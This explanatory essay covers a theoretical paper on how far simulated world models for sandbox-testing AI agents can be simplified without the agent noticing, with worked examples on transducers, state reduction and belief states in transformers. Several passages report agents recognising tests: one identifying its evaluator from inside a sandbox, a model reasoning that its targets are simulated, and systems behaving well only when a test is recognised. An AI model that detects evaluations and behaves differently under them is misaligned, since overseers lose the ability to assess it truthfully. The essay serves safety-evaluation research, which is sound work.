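# Fernando Rosas on the limits of world models for testing and interpreting AI agents

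## Testing an agent in a simulated world

An AI agent is a program that takes actions and responds to their results, such as the controller of a robot or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Before deploying an agent, its operator will want to know how it behaves in rare or dangerous situations, and staging those in reality can be slow, expensive or out of the question. A simulated world removes the danger, but accurate simulations need a lot of computing, which limits how many situations the operator can test. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how far an operator can simplify such a world without the agent being able to notice.

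Fernando Rosas is an assistant professor at the University of Sussex and a research fellow at Oxford and Imperial College London. He wrote the paper with Alexander Boyd, of Sussex and the Beyond Institute for Theoretical Science, and Manuel Baltieri, of the company Araya. ARIA, a British public research funder, supported Rosas and Boyd through its Safeguarded AI programme. PIBBSS, an organisation for research on intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, also supported Rosas as an affiliate. The paper is theoretical, with no experiments, and came out as a preprint in April 2025 and then in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*.

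In most AI research, a world model is part of the agent, which uses it to plan. In the proposal behind this work, an evaluator uses it to check the agent. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building safety guarantees from three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against the specification within the model. They argue that tests alone cannot give such guarantees, because testers may miss a serious fault and a system might recognise features that occur only in tests and behave well only when they are present. In their proposal, the world model is mainly the basis for a proof. Rosas and colleagues also consider a less ambitious use, sandboxing, which means running the agent in a closed-off simulation and observing its behaviour.

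### Simulators in use

Robotics already has simulators of this kind. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) retrained the video generator Veo 2 to produce video of what would happen next, given the first camera images of a scene and a series of robot poses. A robot policy (the program that turns images and instructions into movements) then runs inside the generated video. People scored each eight-second episode as a success or a failure. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, using eight versions of the policy and five tasks.

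For one policy, the team changed the background, added distracting objects or asked for an unfamiliar object. Predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. The simulator also ranked the changes by difficulty almost correctly. But the success rates it predicted were too low in every case, and in some videos an object appeared from nowhere.

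A later paper, *PlayWorld* (2026), reports a similar figure, a correlation of 0.88 across a varied set of policies, using 20 real and 50 simulated runs of each. It warns that predictions can be far off if the simulator hallucinates successes. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that recordings of robots show mostly successes, which leaves a world model poorly prepared to predict failures, so they trained theirs further on deliberately altered actions. For software agents, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones.

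Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models on a scale from 0 to 5, on which a trained black-box simulator is level 1. These systems all seem to belong at that level. They are also large and expensive to run, which motivates the question *AI in a vat* addresses.

### The argument from the vat

The title refers to an old thought experiment, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam put into its modern form in 1981. Someone places a brain in a vat and connects it to a computer, which reads the signals the brain sends out and returns plausible sensations. The brain may have no way to tell. Rosas and colleagues put an AI agent in the brain's place and take the operator's side. Their reasoning comes down to three steps:

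1. The agent meets its world only through the actions it takes and the outcomes it gets back. (An outcome may bundle an observation with a reward.)
2. If two worlds give the same probabilities of outcomes for every sequence of actions, no agent can tell them apart, however capable it is.
3. So the operator may use any world in that class, and can choose among them by cost or by what each one helps to explain.

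Step 2 follows from step 1. The agent's next action depends on its record of past actions and outcomes, perhaps with some randomness of its own. If the first outcome has the same probabilities in both worlds, the record starts out with the same statistics in both. The agent's next action then has the same statistics too, as does the next outcome, and so on for the rest of the run. Any test the agent might devise is a calculation on that record. A cleverer agent can do a better calculation, but it still can't tell the worlds apart because the record contains no trace of the difference.

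A simulation could leave out a great deal. For a simple robot, it could in principle include the quantum dynamics of the whole planet, but almost none of that would ever affect what reaches the robot's sensors.

### Interfaces, world models and transducers

A small example helps with the definitions. Rosas and colleagues describe a robot with a deck of cards; four cards are enough here, two red and two black, in random order. At each step the robot sees the colour of the top card and nothing else. It then either moves that card to the bottom or shuffles the whole deck. A full description of this world says which card lies in which position, so it has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 states. (For 52 cards the number is 52!, about 8 × 10⁶⁷. The paper prints 13!, which is a slip.)

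The *interface* is the full set of probabilities of outcome sequences given action sequences. It covers everything the agent can detect about its world. For example, if the robot moves the first card to the bottom, the chance that the first two colours it sees are both red is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, because after a red first card only one of the other three is red. If it shuffles instead, the chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The interface contains such probabilities for sequences of every length, but not the cards themselves.

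Future actions can never affect past outcomes. Formally, the probability of the outcomes up to time t must be the same whichever actions come after t. Rosas and colleagues call an interface that meets this condition anticipation-free. The deck more than meets it, because the robot sees each colour before it acts.

A *world model* is a hidden process that, combined with the agent's actions, produces the outcomes of the interface. Its states s₀, s₁, s₂, … must meet two conditions. First, given the current state and action, nothing earlier helps predict the current outcome. Second, given the history so far, the states up to now don't depend on future actions. Both conditions hold when the state is the order of the cards.

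This definition still allows the next state to depend on the entire past, which would make a simulation awkward to run. A *transducer* rules that out. It is a machine with a memory state that takes in an action, gives out an outcome and updates its state, each with set probabilities. Write κ(y, s′ | a, s) for the probability that a machine in state s, given action a, produces outcome y and moves to state s′. The probability of a whole run is then a product with one factor per step:

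p(y₀,…,yₜ, s₀,…,sₜ₊₁ | a₀,…,aₜ) = p(s₀) · κ(y₀, s₁ | a₀, s₀) · κ(y₁, s₂ | a₁, s₁) · … · κ(yₜ, sₜ₊₁ | aₜ, sₜ)

Summing this over all sequences of hidden states gives back the interface. For the deck, p(s₀) is 1/24 for every order. Moving a card leads to one new order, while shuffling leads to each of the 24 with probability 1/24. Of the 24 orders, 12 have a red card on top and four have red cards in both top positions. The formula therefore gives a probability of two reds of 4/24 = 1/6 after a move and 12/24 × 12/24 = 1/4 after a shuffle, which both agree with the direct count.

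A program with no cards in it can have the same interface as the deck. It keeps a list of the colours shown since the last shuffle and draws the next colour with the same odds as the deck would. After a single red, for example, the next colour is red with probability 1/3. Once the program has shown four colours without a shuffle, it repeats them in order. This program is also a transducer, and the robot could not distinguish it from the deck by any sequence of moves and shuffles.

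*From monoliths to modules* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, proves that a set of outcome probabilities obeys the rule about future actions exactly when some transducer generates it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to agents themselves, adds that every interface has infinitely many transducers. For example, adding a coin that flips at every step and influences nothing turns the 24-state deck into a 48-state machine with the same interface. The operator wants to reduce the number of states instead, for instance by merging those that behave identically.

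A partially observed Markov decision process, or *POMDP*, is a transducer with restrictions. It is the standard model in reinforcement learning of an agent that sees only part of the world's state. In the usual version, the probability of each observation depends on the state, and the probability of each reward depends on the state and action. The probability of the next state also depends on the state and action, but not on what the agent observed.

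The deck with its 24 orders fits this pattern. The list-keeping program does not, because its next state depends on the colour it has just drawn. The shuffle fixes the order of all the deck's coming colours, while the program picks each colour at random as it shows it. A model of what an agent knows needs the same kind of dependence as the program, because it has to change with what the agent sees.

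If the actions don't affect the outcomes, a transducer reduces to a *hidden Markov model*, in which a hidden state changes at random and produces signals. A robot that only watched someone else handle the cards would need only this simpler model.

### What the argument demands

The vat argument is valid, so any doubts must be about its premises. Step 1 holds only if the interface includes everything that reaches the agent, which for a computer program can include file names, error messages or the delay before a reply. The UK AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures.

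Step 2 requires a match for every sequence of actions, including ones that no agent has yet tried. Suppose an operator replaces the deck with a simple simulator that shows red half the time, regardless of which cards came before. A robot that always shuffles will never find a discrepancy, so an operator who tested only shuffling robots would think the simulator was perfect. But a robot that keeps moving cards to the bottom will see three reds in a row in one run out of eight, which is impossible with the real deck because it has only two red cards.

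Existing simulators have the same problem. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that how closely a simulator matches reality depends on the policies tested, and that one tuned on familiar policies may misrank a controller that reaches new states or exploits a modelling artefact. *GlobeBench* (2026) cites cases where a simulator for software agents applies a nonexistent rule and blocks an action that the real environment would have accepted.

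In practice, engineers ask for much less than a match between simulation and reality. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between simulated and real success rates as its main measure, which is reasonable for choosing the best of several policies. But if three policies succeed 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the time in reality and 20, 30 and 40 per cent in simulation, the correlation is 1 even though every simulated rate is half the real one. The errors also vary in direction. DeepMind's simulator made its robots look worse than they were, whereas the two that *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares made the tasks too easy. Even a very high correlation therefore gives little reason to think that an agent could not tell simulation from reality, and none of these tests was designed to show that.

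The operator also needs a way to obtain the true interface. Even with two actions and two colours, ten steps allow 1,024 action sequences, each with probabilities for 1,024 outcome sequences. That makes more than a million numbers, too many to measure one by one. In practice, the operator has to start from a detailed model that is already trustworthy and simplify it. The theory can produce a simulation that needs less computation, but it can't correct errors in the original model.

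Small errors also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved within it holds in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37 per cent after a thousand steps.

Rosas concedes that perfect reconstruction, though useful for laying foundations, is of little practical use. The hard part, in Rosas's view, is defining "almost perfect". Rosas and colleagues leave that to future work but suggest some candidates, including methods that give up a little accuracy to use less memory.

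The interface covers only what affects the agent, so it may miss what the operator wants to find out, since harm often falls on people the agent never perceives. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model detailed enough to express the safety specification, including quantities that nobody observes directly. If every shuffle damaged something out of the robot's sight, a model reduced to colours would leave out the most important fact. The operator could keep such facts in the model as additional outcomes, but this would make the model larger.

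An exact match gives an agent no evidence that it is in a simulation, but it does not remove any suspicion the agent already had. Current models have such suspicions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently reasons, on invalid grounds, that the people it is targeting are simulated as part of a test. The study found similar results for other companies' models.

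## The smallest world model

Every interface has at least one transducer, because a machine can use the full record of actions and outcomes so far as its state. It then draws each new outcome with the probability that the interface assigns after that record. Rosas and colleagues prove that this works for every interface, and compare the machine to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget. The machine is a poor simulator because the number of possible records multiplies at every step, but it guarantees that an operator has a transducer to start from when looking for a smaller one.

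### Merging states

The usual way to shrink a transducer is *bisimulation*, which merges states that behave identically. It sorts the states into classes. Two states s and s′ may share a class only if, for every action a, outcome y and class C,

Σ κ(y, s″ | a, s) = Σ κ(y, s″ | a, s′), where both sums run over the states s″ in C.

In words, the two states must give the same probability to each pair of outcome and next class. The reduced machine has one state per class and keeps the original interface.

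The condition must apply to the outcome and the next class as a pair. The definition printed in *AI in a vat* checks them separately, which is too weak. Suppose a machine in state S tosses a fair coin and then shows the same face for ever, while in state D it tosses a fair coin and then shows the opposite face for ever. Both states show heads with probability 1/2, and both lead to "heads for ever" with probability 1/2, so they pass the separate checks. But a run from S can begin with two heads, which is impossible from D, so merging the states would change the interface. The proofs in the paper's appendix use the joint condition, so the mistake is only in the printed definition.

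In the four-card deck the robot sees only colours, so the natural classes for the 24 orders are the six colour patterns: RRBB, RBRB, RBBR, BRRB, BRBR and BBRR. Each pattern contains four orders, because the two red cards can swap places and so can the two black ones. The four orders in a pattern show the same top colour. Moving the top card to the bottom turns every order in RRBB into one in RBBR, and the other patterns rotate in the same way. A shuffle produces each pattern with probability 4/24 = 1/6. The joint condition therefore holds, so the model shrinks from 24 states to 6.

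The patterns cannot be merged further, because a robot that keeps moving cards sees a different sequence of four colours from each one. For a full deck of 52 cards, the same step reduces about 8 × 10⁶⁷ states to about 5 × 10¹⁴.

### When merging stops too early

Bisimulation can fail to merge states that no agent could tell apart. Cakir, Saleemi and Zimmermann (2021) give a four-state example in *On the Theory of Stochastic Automata*. In one state, the machine tosses a fair coin and stays there. In another, it tosses a fair coin and then picks one of two weighted coins, with equal probability, for the next toss. The two coins have opposite weights, so the next toss is also fair overall, and the machine then returns to a state with a fair coin. Both states produce only fair tosses, but bisimulation keeps them separate because the states that follow them belong to different classes. They can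 be merged by keeping one and redirecting to it every transition that led to the other.

A state can also be redundant without behaving like any other single state. Suppose a machine has one state that always shows heads, another that always shows tails, and a third that shows the result of a fair coin toss and then moves to the matching state. All three behave differently, but starting in the third gives the same interface as starting in one of the first two with equal probability, so the machine doesn't need the third. Cakir and colleagues prove that a state can be removed in this way whenever its outcome probabilities are a weighted average of the other states'.

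A table with one row per state and one column per sequence of actions and outcomes can reveal redundancies of every kind. Each entry is the probability of those outcomes, given those actions, if the machine starts in that state. The *canonical dimension* is the number of linearly independent columns, meaning columns that are not sums, differences or multiples of one another. It always equals the number of linearly independent rows. The table has infinitely many columns, but for a machine with n states, sequences of up to n − 1 steps are enough to determine the dimension. The coin machine with three states has dimension 2. The six-pattern deck has dimension 6, because for each pattern there is a sequence of four colours that is certain from that pattern and impossible from the others.

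### A box with two bits

Sometimes the dimension is smaller than the number of states and no ordinary transducer can close the gap. Suppose that a box holds two bits, so its state is 00, 01, 10 or 11. The agent can set both bits to any values it likes, which returns a blank outcome. Or it can read one bit, first or second, after which the box redraws both bits at random. The columns that matter are these:

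| State | Any outcome | First bit reads 1 | Second bit reads 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every other column is a combination of these three, because the old bits have no influence after the agent sets or reads them. The canonical dimension is therefore 3.

An ordinary transducer for this interface needs at least four states. After the agent sets the bits to 01, reading the first bit must return 0 and reading the second must return 1, both with certainty. Every state the transducer could then be in must therefore guarantee both results. Each of the other three settings requires a different pair of results, so no state can work for two settings.

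The last two columns place the four states at the corners of a square, and no corner is an average of the other three. But any four points in a plane are linearly related, and here the row for 11 equals the row for 01 plus the row for 10 minus the row for 00. Cakir and colleagues describe a five-state automaton, due to Shimon Even in 1965, in which four of the states also form a square.

### Negative weights

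A *generalised transducer* makes use of such relations by allowing negative weights. Its outcome probabilities come from a product of matrices:

p(y₀,…,yₜ | a₀,…,aₜ) = uᵀ · A(yₜ|aₜ) · … · A(y₀|a₀) · v

In an ordinary transducer, v lists the starting probabilities of the states, A(y|a) holds the numbers κ for one action and outcome, and u is a column of ones that adds up the result. None of these numbers is negative. A generalised transducer may contain negative numbers as long as every outcome probability on the left is still correct. Its state weights can be *quasi-probabilities*, which sum to one but may include negative values.

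The box now needs only the states 00, 01 and 10. When the agent sets both bits to 1, the machine gives these states the weights −1, 1 and 1. The chance that the first bit reads 1 is the weight of 10, which is 1. The chance that it reads 0 is the weight of 00 plus the weight of 01, which is −1 + 1 = 0. The second bit works the same way. The agent never observes the negative weight, because it is always added to a positive one.

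The redraw after a reading should give each of the four original states a weight of 1/4. Replacing the 1/4 weight on 11 with its equivalent in the other three states leaves a weight of 0 on 00 and 1/2 each on 01 and 10. The reduced machine therefore represents two random bits as an even mixture of 01 and 10, in which the bits always differ. The agent cannot discover this because it can read only one bit before the next redraw.

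Theorem 2 of *AI in a vat* states that this kind of reduction is always available. If a generalised transducer has more states than its canonical dimension, a linear transformation turns it into a smaller one with the same interface. The appendix gives a recipe based on *singular value decomposition*, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions in a table of numbers and measures how much each contributes. It has three steps:

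1. Build a table of outcome probabilities with one column per state and one row per sequence, and decompose it.
2. Discard the directions whose singular value is zero, since they affect no outcome.
3. Collect the remaining directions as the columns of a matrix C, and replace each matrix T of the old machine by CᵀTC.

For the box, let the rows be the four possible readings: first bit 0, first bit 1, second bit 0 and second bit 1. The singular values are then 2, √2, √2 and 0. The direction with value zero is (1, −1, −1, 1) for the states 00, 01, 10 and 11, so it records whether the two bits agree. The reduction discards exactly that fact. The three directions that remain record the total weight and the values of the first and second bits, and a change of coordinates turns them into the weights used above. (The appendix says to keep the left singular vectors, but with its layout only the right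 ones have one entry per state.)

### Is the dimension a lower limit?

Theorem 1 makes the stronger claim that if a transducer's canonical dimension equals its number of states, no transducer with fewer states can generate the same interface. A machine that draws each coin toss one step in advance is a counterexample. It stores heads or tails, shows the stored face, and then draws the next one at random. Its two states have linearly independent rows, because one always shows heads next and the other always shows tails, so its canonical dimension is 2. But if the first stored face is also random, the agent sees only independent fair tosses, which a one-state machine can generate.

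The gap can be arbitrarily large. A simulator that stores ten tosses in advance has 1,024 states and dimension 1,024, even though one state would be enough.

The theorem fails here because it doesn't account for where the machine starts. The stored coin starts with equal weights on its two states and returns to equal weights after every toss, so the difference between the states never affects what the agent observes. The theorem holds if we also assume that the weights reachable from the start span the whole space of states. We can show this with a table that has a row for every past and a column for every future, where each entry is the probability of that past followed by that future. A machine with k states can't produce a table with more than k independent rows, because the past affects the future only through the k weights on those states. If the dimension is n and the reachable weights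 span all n directions, the table has n independent rows, so every machine for that interface needs at least n states.

The deck meets the extra premise because, after three moves without a shuffle, the robot's record determines the colour pattern, and any of the six patterns can result. Six is therefore the minimum number of states for the deck, even if negative weights are allowed.

Rosas and colleagues refer to Cakir and colleagues for the proof, but the corollary they cite establishes only that full dimension leaves no two states equivalent. Cakir and colleagues also compare machines differently, calling two automata equivalent if they can produce the same behaviours across all starting distributions. The stored coin is then not equivalent to a one-state machine, because someone could start it with heads stored for certain. Theorem 1 is correct under that definition, but *AI in a vat*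 defines an interface for one particular starting distribution.

The recipe based on singular values has the same limitation, so it leaves the stored coin with two states. To reach the true minimum, an operator must also remove the directions the machine never enters. Grigoletto and Ticozzi, in *Algebraic Reduction of Hidden Markov Models*, account for the starting condition in this way for machines without actions.

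Finding the smallest ordinary transducer is harder. Some interfaces, including the one for the box, have no ordinary transducer as small as the dimension. When one does exist, Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm for building it. Even the simpler problem for hidden Markov models is not fully solved.

### Fewer states may need more memory

*AI in a vat* uses the number of states as a measure of memory. This is fair for ordinary transducers, because a running simulation has to store only the label of its current state. For example, merging all orders of a 52-card deck that share a colour pattern shortens this label from 226 bits to 49.

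A generalised transducer is never in one particular state, so its simulation must store the whole vector of weights. Suppose negative weights reduce a machine from 1,000 states to 100. Simulating the original machine requires storing a 10-bit label, while simulating the reduced one requires storing 100 numbers, which take 6,400 bits at 64 bits each. The same effect occurs on a smaller scale with the box, where the original machine has four states to label but the reduced machine passes through five different vectors, one for each of the four settings and one for the redrawn box.

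The smaller model does help an operator who wants exact probabilities, for example to prove that some outcome is rare, because that calculation has to carry a weight for every hidden state anyway. Going from 1,000 states to 100 makes the vector of weights ten times shorter and the full matrix for each action and outcome a hundred times smaller. So negative weights are more useful for calculating with a world model than for running an agent in it.

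An operator can still run an agent in such a model. At each step, the program calculates the probability of every outcome, draws one and updates the vector. Rosas and colleagues' statement that trajectories "cannot be sampled" applies to the hidden states. After the agent sets the box to 11, the states 00, 01 and 10 have probabilities −1, 1 and 1, so the program cannot draw one of them. The operator gets a correct record of outcomes, but no account of what happened in the world to produce them.

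This is the loss of interpretability that the paper describes. The reduced machine also loses some information entirely. An even mixture of 00 and 11 has the weights 0, 1/2 and 1/2 in the reduced machine, and so does an even mixture of 01 and 10, so an operator can no longer tell whether the bits agree.

### Splitting a world into modules

A large world model may also be easier to handle in parts. *From monoliths to modules* works out when one transducer is equivalent to a network of smaller ones. It begins with the reverse process, composition. Suppose one machine turns an input x into an output y, and a second machine receives both x and y and produces z. A state of the combined machine is a pair of states, one from each part, and the probability of a joint step is the product of the two separate probabilities. In matrix form,

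V(y,z|x) = T(y|x) ⊗ U(z|x,y)

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Repeating this step lets a designer build any network in which information flows one way.

One example is a gridworld, a standard toy environment in which an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid. One transducer tracks the horizontal position and responds only to left and right, while another tracks the vertical position and responds only to up and down. A third receives both positions and outputs rewards, and it can have its own memory if the reward depends on where the agent has been.

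On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a single machine that tracks position has 10,000 states, and its transition matrix for one action has 100 million entries. The two trackers, one for each coordinate, need only 10,000 entries each. The split makes the description far smaller and lets the parts run in parallel, though the state label is no shorter because the agent still has two coordinates. The split also keeps every state meaningful, unlike a reduction with negative weights.

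Splitting an existing model into modules requires a test of which variables belong together. If the hidden variables are known, the test is *intransducibility*. For a given set of inputs, outputs and candidate memory, it measures how much information the past adds about future outputs and memory once the present memory and future inputs are known. The measure is zero exactly when the three form a transducer, because a transducer's present memory already contains everything relevant from the past. The algorithm finds the smallest group of outputs and hidden variables that passes the test, splits it off as a module and repeats the search on the rest.

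The paper illustrates this with an imaginary Mars rover. Camera images depend on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so navigation becomes one module. The rover's commands don't affect the weather, so the weather becomes another. The battery and internal temperature have to stay in the same module, because the heater drains the battery and the battery works less well in the cold.

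*Acausality* is the corresponding test when the hidden variables are unknown. It measures how much past outputs reveal about future inputs once the past inputs are known, summed over all time steps. Suppose one signal consists of random bits and a second repeats it one step later. If the first signal is the input, the acausality is zero. If the second is the input, each output determines the next input, which adds one bit at every step, so the first signal can't be the output of a transducer driven by the second.

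These methods leave several problems open. The algorithm can return different modules depending on how it breaks ties. The sums run over infinite time, so computing them requires further assumptions, such as a finite horizon. The theory also excludes feedback, but an agent in a sandbox chooses its actions in response to what it has seen. Past outcomes then help predict future actions, so the acausality is above zero even if the world is a transducer. To use the test on recorded data, an operator would therefore need runs in which the actions were scripted or randomly generated.

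## What an agent can learn about its world

Rosas and colleagues study what an AI agent can know by starting from its world, an approach they call forward interpretability. Researchers usually question the system or examine its internals. If an agent learns only through its interface, the interface limits what it can know, however the agent is designed. In the four-card deck, for example, the robot sees only colours, so it can never learn which of the two red cards is on top. An operator can therefore reject any explanation of the robot's behaviour that relies on such knowledge, without examining its internals.

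The smallest world model is not much use for describing what an agent could know, because its state can include facts that no agent could have. The deck's six-pattern model, for example, fixes the coming colours before the robot has seen them.

### Models an agent could compute

Rosas and colleagues define three properties that a world model may have:

- It is *predictive* if, given the past and the coming actions, its state adds no information about future outcomes.
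- It is *observable* if its state can be calculated from past actions and outcomes.
- It is *unifilar* if the current state, action and outcome together determine the next state.

The list-keeping program, which records the colours since the last shuffle, has all three properties. The six-pattern model has none of them.

Every observable model is predictive, because a state calculated from the past can't contain information that the past lacks. But a predictive model need not be observable. For example, if we give the list-keeping program a coin that nobody sees and that affects nothing, it remains predictive but is no longer observable. A unifilar model is observable if its starting state is fixed, since anyone with the record can then work out each later state. If the starting state is random, the model may not be observable. A machine that randomly picks heads or tails at the start and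 shows it forever is unifilar, but its starting state determines the first outcome before anything has been recorded, so it isn't predictive.

### Beliefs about hidden states

Any transducer can be turned into a predictive model by replacing its hidden state with a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden states given what the agent has done and seen so far. If b(s) is the current belief, then after action a and outcome y the new belief is

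b′(s′) = (1/Z) · Σ κ(y, s′ | a, s) · b(s), where the sum runs over all states s.

This is Bayes' rule. The number Z makes the new probabilities sum to one and equals the probability of outcome y under the old belief.

Right after a shuffle, each of the deck's six patterns has probability 1/6. The robot sees red and moves the card to the bottom. Only RRBB, RBRB and RBBR have red on top, and the move turns them into RBBR, BRBR and BBRR. Each of these now has probability 1/3, and Z is 1/2. Of the three patterns, only RBBR has red on top, so the chance of a second red is 1/3. If the robot does see red again and moves that card too, only BBRR remains possible, and the robot can predict every colour until the next shuffle.

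Proposition 2 of *AI in a vat* states that these beliefs are the states of a unifilar transducer. This transducer has the same interface as the original machine if its first belief matches the original starting probabilities. An operator could therefore run a simulation whose states are an ideal observer's beliefs about the state of the original machine.

Beliefs can still differ in ways that don't matter. In the two-bit box, no reading can reveal whether the bits agree. If the box had two extra actions, one producing an even mixture of 00 and 11 and the other an even mixture of 01 and 10, an ideal observer would hold a different belief after each, but the agent could never use the difference.

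### The ε-transducer

The *ε-transducer* removes all such differences. It groups two histories into the same state if, for every sequence of future actions, each sequence of future outcomes is equally likely after either history. It can be constructed from the interface alone, without starting from a hidden world.

James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced this construction in 1989 for processes without actions, and Nix Barnett and Crutchfield extended it to machines with inputs and outputs in 2015. It is closely related to predictive state representations in reinforcement learning, which Michael Littman and Richard Sutton proposed in 2001. These describe the agent's situation by its predictions for possible experiments. For the box, two predictions are enough: the chance that the first bit reads 1 and the chance that the second does. The four settings give (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1,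 1), and a redrawn box gives (1/2, 1/2). These five points, the corners of a square and its centre, are the states of the ε-transducer.

Theorem 3 states that merging the equivalent states of any predictive model produces the ε-transducer (leaving aside states that the model never reaches), so no predictive model has fewer states than the ε-transducer. For models that are not predictive, the result can depend on where the merging began.

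The proof rests on two equalities. Suppose a predictive model is in state r after the history h.

1. Since the model is a transducer, its state already contains everything from the past that affects what comes next. So p(future | r, h) = p(future | r).
2. Since the model is predictive, its state adds nothing to the history. So p(future | r, h) = p(future | h).

Every state that can follow h therefore implies the same future as h itself. Sorting the states by the futures they imply gives the same classes as sorting the histories, and those classes are the states of the ε-transducer. (The printed proof also argues, by way of entropy, that a history must lead to a single state. A model with an irrelevant coin is a counterexample, but the theorem doesn't need that step.)

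The list-keeping program illustrates the theorem. Its list holds at most four colours, and after the fourth the program only rotates the list. Counting lists from length zero to four, it has 1 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 6 = 19 states. In 14 of them, the order of the deck is already certain because the list has at least three colours or is RR or BB. These 14 merge into six states, one for each colour pattern. The other five (the empty list, R, B, RB and BR) stay separate because each implies a different future, so the ε-transducer has 11 states.

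### Counting predictive states

The table compares the ε-transducer with the smallest models of the same interface. In the "repeated toss", the machine tosses a fair coin once and then shows the result forever.

| Interface | Smallest generalised model | Smallest ordinary model | ε-transducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fair tosses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated toss | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Two-bit box | 3 | 4 | 5 |
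| Four-card deck | 6 | 6 | 11 |

The extra states represent what the agent does not yet know. A machine for the repeated toss can have two states, "heads for ever" and "tails for ever", if it picks one at the start without showing which. A predictive model also needs a state for the time before the toss. Similarly, the fifth state of the box represents the agent knowing neither of the two bits. An operator could remove this state by having the machine pick one of the four settings at random, but the machine would then contain information that the agent could not get.

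Replacing a simulator's states with an observer's beliefs about them can also make a model smaller. It reduces the simulator that stores ten fair tosses in advance from 1,024 states to one, because the observer always considers every combination of stored tosses equally likely.

Rosas and colleagues use the deck to argue that a predictive model can save a lot of memory. They write that the robot can predict the next colour from just the numbers of red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, which they say takes roughly 13² states. These counts give the right odds during the first pass through the deck, but they fail once the robot has seen every card and the sequence repeats. In a four-card deck, the next colour is red after RRBB and black after BBRR, although the counts are the same. The order matters even earlier, because RB and BR also have the same counts, but the third card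 after RB will be red and the third card after BR will be black.

For a deck with n red and n black cards, let C be the number of colour patterns. The ε-transducer needs C states for when the order is certain and C − 1 for incomplete lists, or 2C − 1 in all. With 52 cards that is about 10¹⁵ states, almost twice the number of colour patterns, so the label of the current state takes 50 bits instead of 49. The deck is therefore a poor example of saving memory, but it shows that a predictive model can need very little extra memory.

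### What a perfect predictor has to store

Rosas and colleagues conclude that the beliefs of any optimal predictive agent "must eventually reach this model", whatever world model the agent uses. *From monoliths to modules* similarly treats the version without actions as a prediction of what an optimal predictor should store. An optimal predictor does need the information in these models, but it need not store it in the same form. If two histories imply different futures, a perfect predictor must be in a different internal state after each, or it would make the same predictions for both. So one can always work out the state of the ε-transducer from the agent's memory. But that memory may hold much more. A language model, for example, keeps the whole text of its context and need not merge histories that imply the same future.

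The conclusion also applies only to an agent that predicts correctly for every sequence of actions. A robot that always shuffles needs only one state to give perfect odds for every colour it will see. An agent that pursues a goal can likewise ignore anything that doesn't affect that goal.

The ε-transducer is more reliable as an upper limit on prediction. If everything an agent knows about this world came through the interface, the agent cannot predict better than the ε-transducer's state allows. An agent that already knew how the simulator generates its random numbers could do better.

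### Beliefs inside transformers

Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks store beliefs. Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. For each position in a text, a transformer carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer.

Adam Shai and colleagues began this work with *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from a process called Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs in this process form a fractal. The researchers recorded the residual stream for all inputs, looked for a linear projection that matched the correct beliefs, and found a two-dimensional one that closely resembled the fractal.

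*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) then examined processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. One of them, the Bloch Walk, has a generalised model with only three dimensions, based on the mathematics of a single quantum bit. Another, the Moon process, has a finite generalised model but no finite quantum one. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, and found that a linear map could turn the activations of both into the belief states of these compact models. Untrained networks fitted badly, so the match came from training.

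A generalised model can be opaque as an account of the world but still useful as a guide to what a network has learned. Describing the Bloch Walk with ordinary hidden states would take infinitely many of them, while the generalised model needs only a few coordinates, which can be read directly from the network. These coordinates have a clear meaning because each point stands for a set of predictions.

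In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested how networks represent beliefs about a world with several parts. They ran three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk processes side by side and combined each set of five outputs into one of 432 symbols, so nothing in the data marked the separate parts. Tracking all five processes together takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but because they are independent, tracking each one separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10 and loses no accuracy. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the residual stream, whereas the joint arrangement would have needed 135. Both arrangements contain the same predictive information, so an operator could not have learned from the ε-transducer which one to look for.

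The evidence so far is correlational, so a probe may find a belief that the network never uses. *Beliefs in feedback* tests whether transformers trained to predict two interacting machines use the beliefs that probes find. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about each machine with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then replaced the part of the residual stream that encoded one belief with the corresponding part from a different sequence. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the network's original predictions and those that Bayes' rule gives for the substituted belief. This kind of steering did not work well for some other processes.

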